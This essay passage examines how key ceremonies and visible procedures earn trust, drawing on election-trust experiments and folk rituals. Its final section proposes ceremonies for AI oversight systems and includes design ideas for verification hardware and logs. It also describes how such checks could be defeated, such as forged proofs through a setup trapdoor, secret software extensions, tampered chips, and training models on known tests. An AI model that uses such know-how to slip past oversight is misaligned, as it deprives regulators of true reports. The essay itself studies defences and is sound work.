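The Trial of the Pyx, held in London since the thirteenth century, combines ritual with testing. A jury examines sample coins from the Royal Mint in solemn surroundings, and the coins have to pass tests of weight and metal. The solemnity may help people accept the result, but an underweight coin would still fail. In Joho the Blog's *Internet Ritual and Trust*, David Weinberger quotes the blogger Keith Dawson, who compared the root key ceremony with the trial. Weinberger remarks that "trust won't anchor itself", then adds that this is contestable. Most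 people, after all, accept coins without having heard of the trial.

To see how a real check differs from a mere display, suppose there is a 10% chance that the organisers of a ceremony will try to cheat.

| What the ceremony does | Chance that they cheated, if nothing looked wrong |
|---|---|
| Impresses the audience but checks nothing | 10% |
| Catches half of all attempts | 5.3% |
| Catches half and deters half of would-be cheats from trying | 2.6% |

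In the second row, 5 ceremonies in 100 involve undetected cheating and 90 are honest, so the chance of cheating in a ceremony that passes is 5 in 95, or about 5%. A ceremony that checks nothing leaves the chance at 10%, however impressive it is. Sceptics complain that its audience may come away as confident as the audience of a ceremony that catches half the cheats.

Most ceremonies mix useful checks with display, so it makes more sense to judge their parts separately.

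| Part of the ceremony | Cheating it makes harder | Cheating it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file's hash aloud | Swapping the file on its way to the room | Rigging the computer that displays the hash |
| Numbered, sealed bags | Using the credentials secretly between ceremonies | Exploiting a flaw inside the HSM |
| Burning a computer | Recovering the secret from it later | Keeping a copy made beforehand |
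| Computing aboard a satellite | Getting at the machine while it holds the secret | Loading a faulty program |
| Telling a legend about a powerful spirit | None | All of the above |

Burning a computer, for example, protects an honest owner from a thief who would otherwise search it, but it gives the audience no good reason to be reassured.

### How many people would have to lie

Defenders of visible procedure can reply that witnesses can make a deception harder to keep secret, even if the audience doesn't understand any cryptography. Two people can hide a private arrangement if both keep quiet, but if they have to stage a false event in front of others, some of those others may have to lie too. Boyle's circle made a similar argument. Shapin quotes Thomas Sprat, who defended the Royal Society by observing that courts decide matters of life and property on the word of two or three witnesses,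 whereas the Society could offer sixty or a hundred.

The advantage grows with time. Suppose that each person in on a fraud has a 2% chance of revealing it each year, independently of the others. One person has an 82% chance of keeping the secret for ten years. Ten people have a 13% chance, and forty people, the number who made an album for Ethereum's ceremony, have about a 0.03% chance. A lay person can follow this argument, which gives them a reason to prefer a crowded ceremony to a private one.

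However, the argument applies only to people whose honest account would expose the fraud. Nobody who watched Tipton's lottery draw had to lie, because they saw nothing wrong. If somebody had tampered with the disc image that all six Zcash stations used, none of the six Witnesses would have had to lie either. The forty musicians could expose an invented recording session, but probably not a faulty program on the four laptops.

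Giving the existing spectators something to check therefore does more than adding new ones. If each of the six Zcash Witnesses had built the disc image from the source code and compared the result with the others', an altered disc would have produced a mismatch at all six stations, and all six Witnesses would have had to lie to hide it.

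## Experiments and surveys on whether visible procedures raise trust

No published study appears to have measured whether a key ceremony or trusted setup makes people trust the result, so all the evidence is indirect. The closest evidence comes from elections, where officials also ask the public to accept the outcome of a procedure that few people can inspect. Experiments on open government and folk rituals add some hints.

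Vysna (2020), in *The Impact of Blockchain Technology on the Trustworthiness of Online Voting Systems*, reports a small experiment at a university election that compared a voting platform using a blockchain with a control version. Students trusted the blockchain version less. A blockchain isn't a ceremony, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding cryptography reassures people. Some designers hope that systems that let voters check the count cryptographically will do better. Haney, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) describe that hope in *U.S. Election Expert Perspectives on End-to-end Verifiable Voting Systems*, but they studied the views of election experts, not voters.

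### Tours and videos of election offices

Election officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, regularly met residents who distrusted the 2020 election. The county offers two-hour tours of its election centre, where visitors see the ballot vault and the counting room and can question the officials who guide them. Prather and Kousser (2024), in *Can election facility tours increase trust in elections?*, asked about 200 visitors the same questions at the start and end of the tour. Average trust in the county's elections rose from 3.57 to 3.82 on a four-point scale. Among the 57 Republicans, it rose from 3.09 to 3.53. Later figures from Harvard's Ash Center are almost the same.

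Democrats gained only 0.05, but they had started at 3.95 and had almost no room to rise, so the tours can't show that Republicans are easier to persuade. The study also had no control group, the visitors had chosen to come, and some may have given more favorable answers after two hours with their hosts. Prather and Kousser suspect that talking to officials accounts for part of the increase, since many visitors mentioned it in their comments.

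Experiments with videos avoid some of these problems because researchers randomly assign who sees which video. Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026) report three such experiments from the 2024 election year in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments*. In one, the official who had explained Maricopa's safeguards in a television interview repeated the explanation word for word in a studio, so the researchers could compare news with advertising. In another, people in the San Francisco Bay Area saw one of two videos about Contra Costa County. The first focused on a few safeguards and emphasized that staff had checked each vote four times. The second mentioned some of the same safeguards and then quickly listed 46 others.

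| What people saw | What the comparison group saw | Sample | Change in trust (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television interview about Maricopa | Car commercial | 4,538 | +0.27 |
| Same words in a studio video | Car commercial | Same survey | +0.27 |
| Federal video adapted for one state | National version of the video | 3,551 | +0.16 |
| "4 Times" video | Car commercial | 1,515 | +0.17 |
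| "48 Steps" video | Car commercial | Same survey | +0.08 |
| Posters about safeguards | Unrelated posters | Same survey | No clear effect |

A rise of 0.27 is equivalent to about one viewer in four moving up a step, say from "somewhat" to "very" confident, and nobody moving down. The table shows trust in the place that the message described. The Maricopa videos did little or nothing for trust in the viewers' own states or in the country as a whole. Gaudette, Hill and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that a single national video raised trust in other states' elections by only 0.047 on the same kind of scale. If ceremonies work similarly, a good one might raise trust in one key or one set of parameters without changing opinions of the wider system.

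The messages also changed what people said more than what they planned to do. In the Bay Area, none of the videos or posters made people more willing to vote, work at a polling station or visit a website about election safeguards. The website result is discouraging for ceremony organisers, who would like a reassured public to look at the record.

### Parties and the passage of time

In the randomised experiments, the effects differed little by party. Gaudette and colleagues found that their videos were no less effective among Republicans than among others. *Can official messaging on trust in elections break through partisan polarization?* reports experiments with nearly 8,500 Americans after the 2022 midterm elections. One 30-second message from state or local officials raised trust in their state's elections by about a fifth of the initial gap in trust between Democrats and Republicans.

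Winning has a much larger effect. States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections* reports that 27% of Republicans surveyed before the 2024 election were very confident that their vote would count as they intended. By December, after their candidate had won, 52% were. Among Democrats, the figure fell from two-thirds before the election to 45% by March 2025. These opposite shifts are unlikely to come from anything voters learned about how officials count votes.

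Evidence on how long the effects last is mixed. UC San Diego's *How to Build Trust in Elections*, a collection of research summaries, describes an experiment in which videos raised trust even when viewers then saw unverified claims of fraud, but the effect had gone a week later. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) concludes that the right information can have a lasting effect. Election officials can repeat a message before every vote, but a trusted setup usually happens once and people may rely on it for years, so an effect that fades within a week would be of very little use to the setup's organisers.

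### What people want from an audit

Like a trusted setup, a risk-limiting audit gives a strong mathematical guarantee that sounds weak. Officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. Suppose a machine reports that candidate A beat candidate B by 60% to 40% among three million voters. If A didn't win, the machine must have given A at least 300,000 of B's votes, a tenth of all ballots, because each such error changes the lead by two. The chance that 50 randomly chosen ballots would include none of these errors is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

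Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021), in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, described an election with a risk-limiting audit to 105 US residents. At first, 70% thought that such an audit would or might strengthen their confidence in the result. The researchers then told them how many ballots the auditors had drawn, which ranged from 51 to 2,372 depending on the margin, and that the auditors were 99% certain of the outcome. The share who thought so fell to 44%, and a third of the participants switched from a positive answer to a negative one.

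The median participant wanted officials to check 6.9% of the ballots, or about 200,000. Participants named their preferred number just before learning the real one, which may have made the real one look even smaller. Still, the study suggests that an accurate explanation can reduce trust in a sound procedure. Similarly, the guarantee that only one participant in a trusted setup has to be honest is strong, but it could alarm someone hearing it for the first time. The size of a ceremony like Ethereum's may reassure that person more.

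*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) tested which features of an audit matter, using a sample of 2,000 Americans. Learning only that an audit had confirmed a presidential result made no difference to people's confidence. Those who also learned that the audit had changed the vote total by 0.02% or by 1% became slightly more confident that the right candidate had won (the estimated effects were 0.060 and 0.055, with a standard error of about 0.03), but no more confident that the election was secure.

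In a second experiment, participants repeatedly compared two counties whose audits differed in six ways and chose the one with the more reliable result. Counties gained most from publishing the findings and lost most from keeping them from the public. People also preferred an audit of 10% of the ballots to one of 1%. The number of errors had no consistent effect, though audits that found ten errors did a little better than those that found none or a hundred. This slight preference for ten errors fits Boyle's habit of admitting small failures and is mildly encouraging for IANA.

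How audit results are presented seems to matter, as well as whether they are published. In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,439 people in Florida. Some saw their own county's audit report, some saw an interactive website with images of another county's ballots, and a control group saw neither. The researchers conclude that audit results can raise confidence and that the interactive format is promising. A website that lets visitors look up a single ballot resembles the tool that let contributors to Ethereum's ceremony find their own entries in the transcript.

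### Who does the watching

Foreign and local observers monitored Tunisia's first democratic parliamentary election under its new constitution in October 2014. *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility* (Bush and Prather, 2017) describes a national survey during the following week in which interviewers rolled dice to decide what each person would hear. About 400 people heard favourable findings from the observers' reports, such as clean campaigns. Another 400 or so heard unfavourable ones, such as allegations of vote buying, and about 200 heard nothing about observers.

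People who heard the good news rated the election's credibility 0.10 points higher on a four-point scale than people who heard the bad news. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), and neither group differed clearly from people who had heard nothing. For comparison, supporters of the winning party rated the election about half a point higher than everyone else.

Voters for Ennahda, the main losing party and the group that most needed persuading, differed from the average. Criticism from observers reduced their trust considerably, while praise did not increase it. Bush and Prather suggest that these voters may have been unsure about the election and updated their beliefs sensibly, or may have welcomed a reason to doubt a result they disliked. If the same is true of key ceremonies, one critical participant like Peter Todd could affect doubters more than a dozen satisfied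 ones.

Whether the observers were American or Tunisian made no clear difference in that experiment. But Bush and Prather, in *Who's There?*, draw on a large Tunisian experiment to argue that observers make an election more credible only if local people think they are unbiased and able to detect fraud. Key ceremonies have trouble meeting both conditions, because the people most able to detect a problem often belong to the same profession as the organisers.

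Americans also disagree about who is unbiased. In the audit experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, Republicans and independents preferred outside contractors to election officials, while Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues connect this with Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians had hired outsiders to re-examine the 2020 vote. Within a few years, "independent" auditors had become associated with a party. Another survey experiment, *Inspiring Confidence and Easing Insecurity in the Pre-election period* (Espinoza, 2025), found that people expected less fraud after reading that officials were recruiting military veterans as election workers. Veterans have no special skill at counting votes, so their reputation probably explains most of the effect. Opponents can attack a reputation too. *Blaming the Refs* finds that governments can weaken the effect of critical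 observers' reports by disputing them, though this depends on the audience.

### When openness helps and when it backfires

De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) question the common belief that open decisions are more acceptable. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", in which the public can watch the whole process, from "transparency in rationale", in which officials decide in private and explain their reasons afterwards. Careful explanations could make people see a decision as significantly more legitimate. Fishbowl transparency did better than this only if the public saw a respectful and rational discussion.

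They tested these ideas by giving people short descriptions of decisions made in schools. The abstract of the published paper, which appears in The Living Library's *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, says that transparency can generate legitimacy but calls the idea of a simple positive relationship naive. *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (De Fine Licht, 2014) starts from studies in which openness made decisions seem less legitimate, and suggests that the effect of openness depends on the subject of the decision.

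UC San Diego reports that Americans trusted Arizona's election results less after learning that the count had taken several days, although a slow count is normal. A short factual message beforehand explaining why counting takes time prevented this loss of trust. Similarly, a viewer who sees engineers struggling with a jammed safe may conclude that something is wrong unless someone has explained in advance that safes sometimes jam and what happens when they do.

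*Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* describes a survey experiment in which secret negotiations reduced support for international trade and environmental agreements, whatever the agreements contained. Together, these studies suggest that organisers lose support by hiding a procedure but may gain little from showing all of it if they can explain it well. This conclusion concerns only acceptance, and a full recording can still help an expert find a mistake that a polished explanation leaves out.

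### Rituals with more steps

Many people in Brazil use *simpatias*, folk rituals for problems such as asthma, bad luck and unfaithful partners. In *Evaluating ritual efficacy*, Legare and Souza (2012) invented pairs of *simpatias* that differed in one feature and asked people how well each would work. In one pair, the shorter version was to squeeze an orange, bury its flesh and drink the juice three times a day. The longer version added peeling the orange and placing the peel on top of the buried flesh.

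In the table, a rating of 1 means most effective and 10 means least effective.

| Participants | Fewer steps | More steps | Less repetition | More repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Brazilians | 6.30 | 4.42 | 6.28 | 4.70 |
| 22 Brazilians who believed in *simpatias* | 5.11 | 3.63 | 5.25 | 4.26 |
| 68 US students | 8.66 | 8.07 | 8.45 | 7.90 |

All three groups thought rituals with more steps or more repetition would work better. The effect was smallest among the American students, who thought none of the rituals would do much. Other ways of making a ritual more elaborate, such as using more objects or naming a particular place, had no clear effect. Legare and Souza think people fall back on ordinary ideas about cause and effect when they can't see how something works, so each extra action looks like another chance to succeed.

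This is awkward for key ceremonies, some of which have a hundred or more scripted steps. A viewer who doesn't understand the cryptography is much like somebody judging the orange. Laying out the equipment and comparing a hash may both make the procedure seem more effective to that viewer, though only the hash comparison is a real check. If so, an organiser could raise viewers' confidence by adding steps that check nothing.

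UT News' *Repetitious, Time-Intensive Magical Rituals Considered More Effective, Study Shows* (2012) compares the rituals to a mechanic's claim that he has inspected something five times, which leads the customer to overestimate his work. The customer has some reason to value repetition, because a second inspection sometimes catches what the first missed, but five inspections with the same faulty gauge are no better than one.

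By contrast, the Contra Costa video that listed 48 steps raised trust less than the one that stressed a few checks. This may be compatible with Legare and Souza's findings, because they added only a few steps to short rituals, whereas the video rushed through dozens. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that the long list distracted viewers from the most important safeguards. The 48-step video worked better for people who had first seen a poster about election safeguards, so a short introduction may help viewers follow a long procedure. Nobody seems to have tested a script as long as a real ceremony's.

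### From elections to key ceremonies

Voters know what an election is for, and most want one side to win, but few people have heard of the DNSSEC root key, and fewer have an opinion about it. Bush and Prather argue that new information most affects people whose beliefs are weak and differ from it. If they are right, a ceremony might change opinions more easily than an election video does. But an opinion formed in a minute during a survey may disappear as quickly, and the effects of some election videos faded, which suggests that it often would.

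Getting people to watch is a bigger obstacle. Boudreau and colleagues used survey companies that paid participants between $1.50 and $3.86, and the researchers checked that they had watched. Hardly anyone will watch a key ceremony without being paid. If a recording raised trust by 0.27 points among its viewers and 1% of the public watched it, average trust would rise by less than 0.003 points. Most people would hear about the ceremony secondhand, if at all, so the views of journalists and engineers would matter more than the footage.

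A technical ceremony is easier to accept at first because no political parties are involved. For the same reason, the small differences between parties in the election experiments are little help in predicting what would happen if a ceremony became controversial. The history of outside election auditors suggests that people would soon divide over whether to trust the witnesses.

The election studies also barely cover participation. Visitors on a tour watch and ask questions but don't help secure the election. *Are Voters Willing to Collectively Secure Elections?* (2025) suggests that letting voters protect the ballots themselves could increase trust, which is close to the hope behind open trusted setups. However, the people who chose to contribute to Ethereum's ceremony probably already trusted the project more than most people did, so comparing them with non-contributors would not show how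 contributing affected their trust.

A more serious gap is that most of these experiments measured only whether trust rose. Under O'Neill's argument, they needed to test whether people could tell a sound procedure from a broken one.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test how much people trust key ceremonies by giving each participant $5 in a digital savings scheme whose safety depends on one. Participants could withdraw the $5 at once or leave it in the scheme and receive $6 later. They would know that some of the ceremonies were flawed and that a thief would empty any account relying on a flawed one. Leaving the money in would pay more on average only if the ceremony had more than a five-in-six chance of being sound. This would measure trust by what people do, and the researchers could repay everyone's losses afterwards.

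The experiment would vary three things independently:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Witnesses | The organisers' staff, outside engineers, or a known critic of the scheme |
| Participation | Reading a report, watching a recording, or helping to carry out the ceremony |
| Real security | Sound, or flawed because somebody has swapped a file |

In the flawed version, the words on the screen would not match the words read aloud, and the written report would print both lists, so ordinary participants could notice the problem if they looked. If the flaw were hidden deep in the software, the two ceremonies would look identical to them. All the witnesses would sign the same description of what they had seen, so that any difference between them came from who they were. The researchers would also decide at random who took part, which no real ceremony has done.

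These features make 18 versions (3 × 3 × 2). The key result is the gap in trust between sound and flawed ceremonies. If helping with a ceremony raised the share of people who left their money in the scheme from 50% to 70%, whether or not the ceremony was sound, taking part would only have reassured them. If the share instead rose to 70% for sound ceremonies and fell to 30% for flawed ones, taking part would have given people a good reason for their decision.

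The study would need about 4,700 people, and the Maricopa video experiment was almost that big. In the Tunisian survey, answers on the four-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.8. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting that participation widened the gap by 0.16 points would require about 780 people in each of the four groups compared (sound and flawed ceremonies, with and without participation). Each group would combine the three kinds of witness, so about 260 people per version would be enough. Asking the same people again after a week and after six months would show whether the effect lasted. A further group could watch a sound ceremony padded with steps that check nothing.

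## What a public ceremony could do for AI oversight systems

Nobody appears to have proposed a public key ceremony for AI oversight. But researchers have designed several systems that would let a regulator or a rival government check how developers train and use AI models without seeing the models. Outsiders would have to take at least four things on trust: how the proofs are set up, how the keys that approve software are made, how the hardware is installed and how the log is kept.

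The closest existing event to a public ceremony for AI oversight takes place privately at Apple. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI models that are too large for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, should be able to read the user's data. PCC protects users' privacy and does not limit what the models may do, so it is not AI oversight, but an oversight system could borrow its methods. An iPhone won't send data to a server that can't prove what software it is running, and a regulator's computer could likewise reject reports from such a server.

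### Setting up the proofs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, has published a draft design for checks between governments that distrust each other. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) proposes that both sides rerun samples of a data centre's work, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second plan for when they become practical enough. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, suggests using such proofs to show that a particular model gave a particular answer, without releasing the model (*Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, 2026).

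Suppose a regulator has approved model A, and the developer must prove that its answers come from A. If the proofs relied on a trusted setup and the developer had the trapdoor, it could answer with an unapproved model B and still pass the regulator's check by forging a proof that the answers came from A.

Rival governments are well suited to running such a setup together. The United States and China could each mix in a secret and destroy it, and neither would have to trust the other's people or machines. But developers change their models often, and a system like Groth16 needs a new second phase whenever the program changes. Rivals could manage one ceremony, but repeating it for every new model design might be too much trouble.

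### Making the keys that approve software

Oversight also needs software that measures what AI chips are doing, and somebody has to decide which version the chips will accept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added security processor that could report on the chip's work or block work that breaks agreed rules. New rules would arrive as software updates. A small group of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, would each hold a private key, and the factory would install the matching public keys in the processor during assembly. The processor would accept an update only if every approver had signed it. Each update would expire after a few months, so that nobody could avoid a new rule by keeping the old software.

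A licence is a simpler tool. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a chip works at full power only while it has a signed licence for a certain amount of computing. The chip stores the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can alter. Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number, so the owner can't copy it to another machine or use it twice.

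Someone who stole the provider's private key could license smuggled chips. Someone who stole enough of the approvers' keys could install measuring software that omits certain training runs. A ceremony is therefore a natural way to create these keys. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how several parties could issue licences together.

The parties also have to agree on what the software does. OpenMined, a non-profit, has shown with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic that organisations can inspect a program together and then run it on private data from several of them without revealing the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks the commercial hardware behind such demonstrations is probably good enough for companies' models. He would not rely on it for state secrets, because its makers did not design it to withstand attacks by a great power.

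### Installing the hardware

Before Apple seals a PCC server, it takes high-resolution images of the components and then activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches a data centre, several Apple teams compare it with records from independent sources while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for a key inside the server. Users' devices check for this certificate before they send any data. X's chat app lacked this kind of automatic check.

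Apple issues the certificates at what it calls a provisioning ceremony. According to Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), members of three separate Apple teams must take part, and one ceremony may cover thousands of servers. They first confirm that they have an approved version of the toolkit that automates most of the steps. Each server must then pass five checks to receive a certificate. The procedure also includes a check that the offline HSMs have issued no certificates outside a ceremony. IANA's numbered bags have a similar purpose.

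Apple commissioned the examination, and the auditors concluded that its controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. An earlier report by Ernst & Young covered the year to July 2025, so there is no gap between the two. But the auditors gave no opinion on Apple's AI services, and they did not examine physical security at the three outside companies whose data centres Apple also uses. Their opinion is intended only for Apple, its business customers and members of one of its security research programmes. Other people can read it at their own risk but "may not rely on" it.

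In 2026 Apple began to extend PCC to Google's data centres, where it can't control the hardware from the factory onwards. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google machines in the system. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation must trace back to at least two built-in keys from independent vendors, so a thief with one vendor's key should not be able to fake it. This is a useful defence against common-cause failure in the hardware, but Apple alone still approves the software.

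Apple's images of a server can show that nobody later swapped a component, but not that the component was sound to begin with. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Aarne and Petrie would therefore start in the factory, with cameras and an inspector from each major bloc. They would also thoroughly test about one in a thousand finished devices. If those tests never miss tampering, the chance of catching at least one of n tampered devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

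| Tampered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Sampling would probably expose a plan to train a large model on thousands of tampered chips, but it would almost certainly miss a single tampered chip. Aarne and Petrie think one such chip might be enough to steal a model.

Cankaya tries to avoid any chip that both sides would have to trust. In his design, small network taps hash all the data that goes in and out of a group of AI servers. The two governments would jointly inspect only simple parts, such as a splitter made of two touching glass fibres, where a microscope can reveal tampering. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure that no cable bypassed the taps. The draft does not cover how to set the system up securely, although a cheat would have the best opportunity during setup.

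Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider having inspectors present at the installation. In one of their methods, hardware must use its private key to answer a challenge every few seconds, to show that the original device is still running. This method fails if the owner has copied the key, and inspectors who watched the installation could help rule that out.

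Broadcasting the installation to the public would add little. Most viewers would learn nothing from watching a technician connect a cable, and the footage might help a saboteur. The installation needs expert witnesses who don't all answer to the owner, and the public would have to judge it mainly by who those witnesses were.

### Keeping the log

Apple publishes a hash of every piece of PCC software in a public log, and users' devices send data only to servers whose software matches an entry. Apple promises to release the software itself within 90 days so researchers can examine it. SecurityWeek reported that Apple's research tools let researchers list the releases and check the log's consistency.

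In an append-only log, each new hash depends on all the earlier entries. Anyone who has kept an old hash can therefore tell if the log's keeper later removes or changes an entry that hash covered. But a dishonest keeper could show one log to researchers and another to a chosen victim, which people can discover only by comparing the hashes they received. They also can't tell from the log whether someone left an event out from the start.

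Cankaya proposes that both governments keep the hashes from the network taps. The hashes leave the data centre through a split fibre, so each government receives an identical copy and records the time of arrival itself. The owner of the data centre keeps the underlying data. Later, the other government picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a sealed facility on its own site. Each side has a computer there that repeats the AI work and checks the result. If the sample passes, the other government learns little more than that. If the owner can't supply data that match a hash, it fails the check.

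Neither government could delete an entry unnoticed, but the public would not have a copy of the log. The governments could easily fix this by publishing a single hash of the whole log at a regular event, where representatives of both would read it aloud, as Verisign's representative does at a root key ceremony. Newspapers could print the hash, and anyone who later received a copy of the log could check that it matched.

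Tang's main proposal would eventually let the public repeat a developer's safety tests. Outsiders can't currently confirm that the model a company tested is the one people are using. Under the proposal, a developer would publish a hash of each model it released and run its tests inside protected hardware that recorded every question and answer. It would then place the model in escrow until a condition set in advance was met, such as public models overtaking it on every risk regulators track. Anyone with enough computing power could then rerun the tests, provided the model runs in a mode that always gives the same answer to the same question.

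A public replay would be better evidence than a filmed safety test, because mismatched hashes or answers would expose a company that had tested a different model. But the replay might come years after release, when the model had already done harm. Until then, people would have to trust the protected hardware and whoever held the model.

### A signing key with nine holders

Suppose several countries agree to report large AI training runs and create an agency to check the reports. A security processor on each AI chip counts the chip's calculations and sends signed totals to the agency. The processor accepts new measuring software only if five of nine key holders have signed it. The agency and its rules are invented, but they combine parts of the real proposals.

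| Holders | Who chooses them |
|---|---|
| 2 from the United States | The US government |
| 2 from China | The Chinese government |
| 2 from different smaller countries | A vote among the other member states |
| 1 from the AI industry | The developers |
| 1 independent security engineer | Scientific academies in the member states |
| 1 citizen | A lottery among volunteers |

No country has more than two holders, so even the United States and China together would need a fifth signature. The citizen could choose an engineer as an adviser, paid by the agency. Without one, the citizen might have no more real control than the election trustees in Idaho.

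The agency could have each of the nine holders make their own key and have the chips require signatures from any five. This is safer than making a single key and splitting it into nine shares, as Estonia does for its elections, because one machine briefly holds the whole key before it is split. Using separate keys also puts on record who signed.

At the founding ceremony, the holders bring their own signing devices, with no more than four from any one manufacturer, so that a fault in one make can't expose five keys. Each device generates a key pair, and its owner reads the hash of the public key aloud. The holders check that all nine public keys appear correctly in a single file, which goes to the chip factories. They then take their devices home. The agency has no copies of the private keys, so unlike ICANN, it could not drill open a box in an emergency and sign without the holders.

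The software expires every three months. A month before each signing, the agency publishes the new source code, the rule the code is supposed to apply, and instructions for building the program. Each holder's engineers build it independently. At the signing, a staff member reads out the hash of the agency's version, and the holders compare it with the one their engineers calculated. A holder who finds a difference, or who thinks the code breaks the agreed rule, can refuse to sign but must give a reason on camera.

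Five refusals stop an update, because only four holders are left to sign. In general, a k-of-n rule lets n − k + 1 holders block a decision. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. A lost key has the same effect as a refusal.

| Signatures required | Holders who could approve bad software together | Refusals or lost keys that stop an update |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
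| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 of 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. An 8-of-9 rule would give the United States and China one each if each country had two holders, but then two lost devices could also halt the system, much as one lost key ruined the cryptographers' election.

If the holders can't agree on an update, the old software will expire and the chips will lock. The holders therefore need a way to extend the old software, which creates an opportunity to cheat. If an extension needed only four signatures, five of the nine holders could sign a stricter update in public while the other four secretly extended the old software for use in their own countries' data centres. If an extension also needs five signatures, at least one holder would have to sign both the update and the extension, which an honest holder would not do. Aarne and Petrie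 suggest a further safeguard, in which the signing devices number their signatures and will not produce two that conflict.

Urgent repairs need a different timetable, because publishing the code a month early would show attackers the flaw. The holders' engineers could examine the repair in private, while the agency published a hash of the code at once and the code itself two weeks later, after the chips had installed it. If the rules allowed for this delay from the start, the agency could say openly that it was withholding the code. Zcash's developers had no such rule when they found the counterfeiting flaw, and they used a cover story.

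### What a citizen, a journalist and an engineer could check

After each signing, the agency publishes the source code, the hash, all the signatures, the reasons for any refusals and an annotated script that helps viewers find each step in the video. It also adds the approved software to a public log. The chips reject software that isn't in the log, so five corrupt holders could not approve a secret version for one favoured company.

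If the agency also tests what AI models can do, it should not publish its questions in advance. Harack points out that developers could train their models to pass known tests, and that a test about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. The agency could publish a hash of the questions beforehand and reveal the harmless ones once it stops using them.

| Person | What they could check | What they would have to take on trust |
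|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Who signed, who refused and why, and whether the hash read aloud matches the published one | Whether the code measures training runs correctly |
| Journalist | Who pays each holder, whether holders tell the same story in private, and whether the notes match the video | Whether the experts they interview have studied the code |
| Engineer | Whether the source code produces the signed program, the signatures are valid and the log is consistent | Whether anybody has copied the holders' keys or built a secret data centre |

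The citizen's checks would take a few minutes and catch a crude swap of the published file. Most people wouldn't run them and would hear about the event from journalists. A journalist would probably find the refusals most useful, because they identify someone with inside knowledge and a reason to talk.

The engineer would also have to buy or borrow some chips to check which public keys they contain. Even after a flawless founding ceremony, chips would accept commands from somebody else if a factory had installed a different list of keys. Aarne and Petrie propose giving security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, and the same programme could let them check for the nine correct keys.

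### Why a ceremony might help

At Apple, three teams of employees have to cooperate to certify a server. The company could order all three to certify a bad one, and outsiders would probably not hear about it. In the example, the agency would need five holders with different employers to approve bad software openly, and the holders' engineers would have to keep quiet too. If each person again had a 2% chance a year of talking, the five holders would have a 36% chance of keeping the plot secret for ten years, and counting their engineers would lower that further. These odds aren't reassuring on their own, but the conspirators would also have to publish the code containing the hidden fault.

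The stronger argument is that rivals can hold the keys. At the root key ceremonies, the officers are respected members of the same profession as the organisers and have little reason to look for a scandal. A Chinese engineer who caught the United States approving dishonest software would be a hero at home, as would an American who caught China doing it. Lay people who distrust both governments could still reason that the two were unlikely to be cheating together, and they wouldn't need to understand the code to do so. The Tunisian research on election observers suggests that a witness who seems biased convinces few people, but here the key holders would be biased in opposite directions.

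Refusal would also be easy to see, since everyone would know how many signatures an update had received. A holder under pressure from a government could decline to sign. In the system that Harack and colleagues describe, refusal could also cost the developer money. Hardware would lock a newly trained model with two keys, one from the developer and one from the verifier, and the developer could not use the model until the verifier released its key. A company that had spent heavily on training would have a good reason to resolve any doubts the verifier had quickly.

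But a holder may refuse for bad reasons. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that secretly discovers a way around the rules. If every approver has to sign, that state can block the repair and become the only state the rules don't bind. The 5-of-9 rule removes this danger as long as the state controls only its own two holders, but it also lets the other holders outvote that state on everything else.

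### Years of operation and the rules themselves

A ceremony conducted honestly in January is weak evidence about a data centre in June, because someone may since have moved a cable, stolen a key or found a flaw in the software. This is a serious objection to any one-off event, and recording more of the event would not answer it.

The best reply is that the ceremony would only be the starting point for checks that continue every day. A chip can use the nine public keys to test each update, the hardware can answer challenges every few seconds, and the random samples in Cankaya's design could come from any moment of the year. Outside inspectors could also stay permanently. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, reports that the head of Anthropic committed in September 2026 to keeping external evaluators on site, and that the head of OpenAI soon followed. If an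 agency could afford only one of permanent evaluators and an elaborate founding ceremony, the evaluators would probably be worth more. They would still need the keys to check that their measuring software was genuine.

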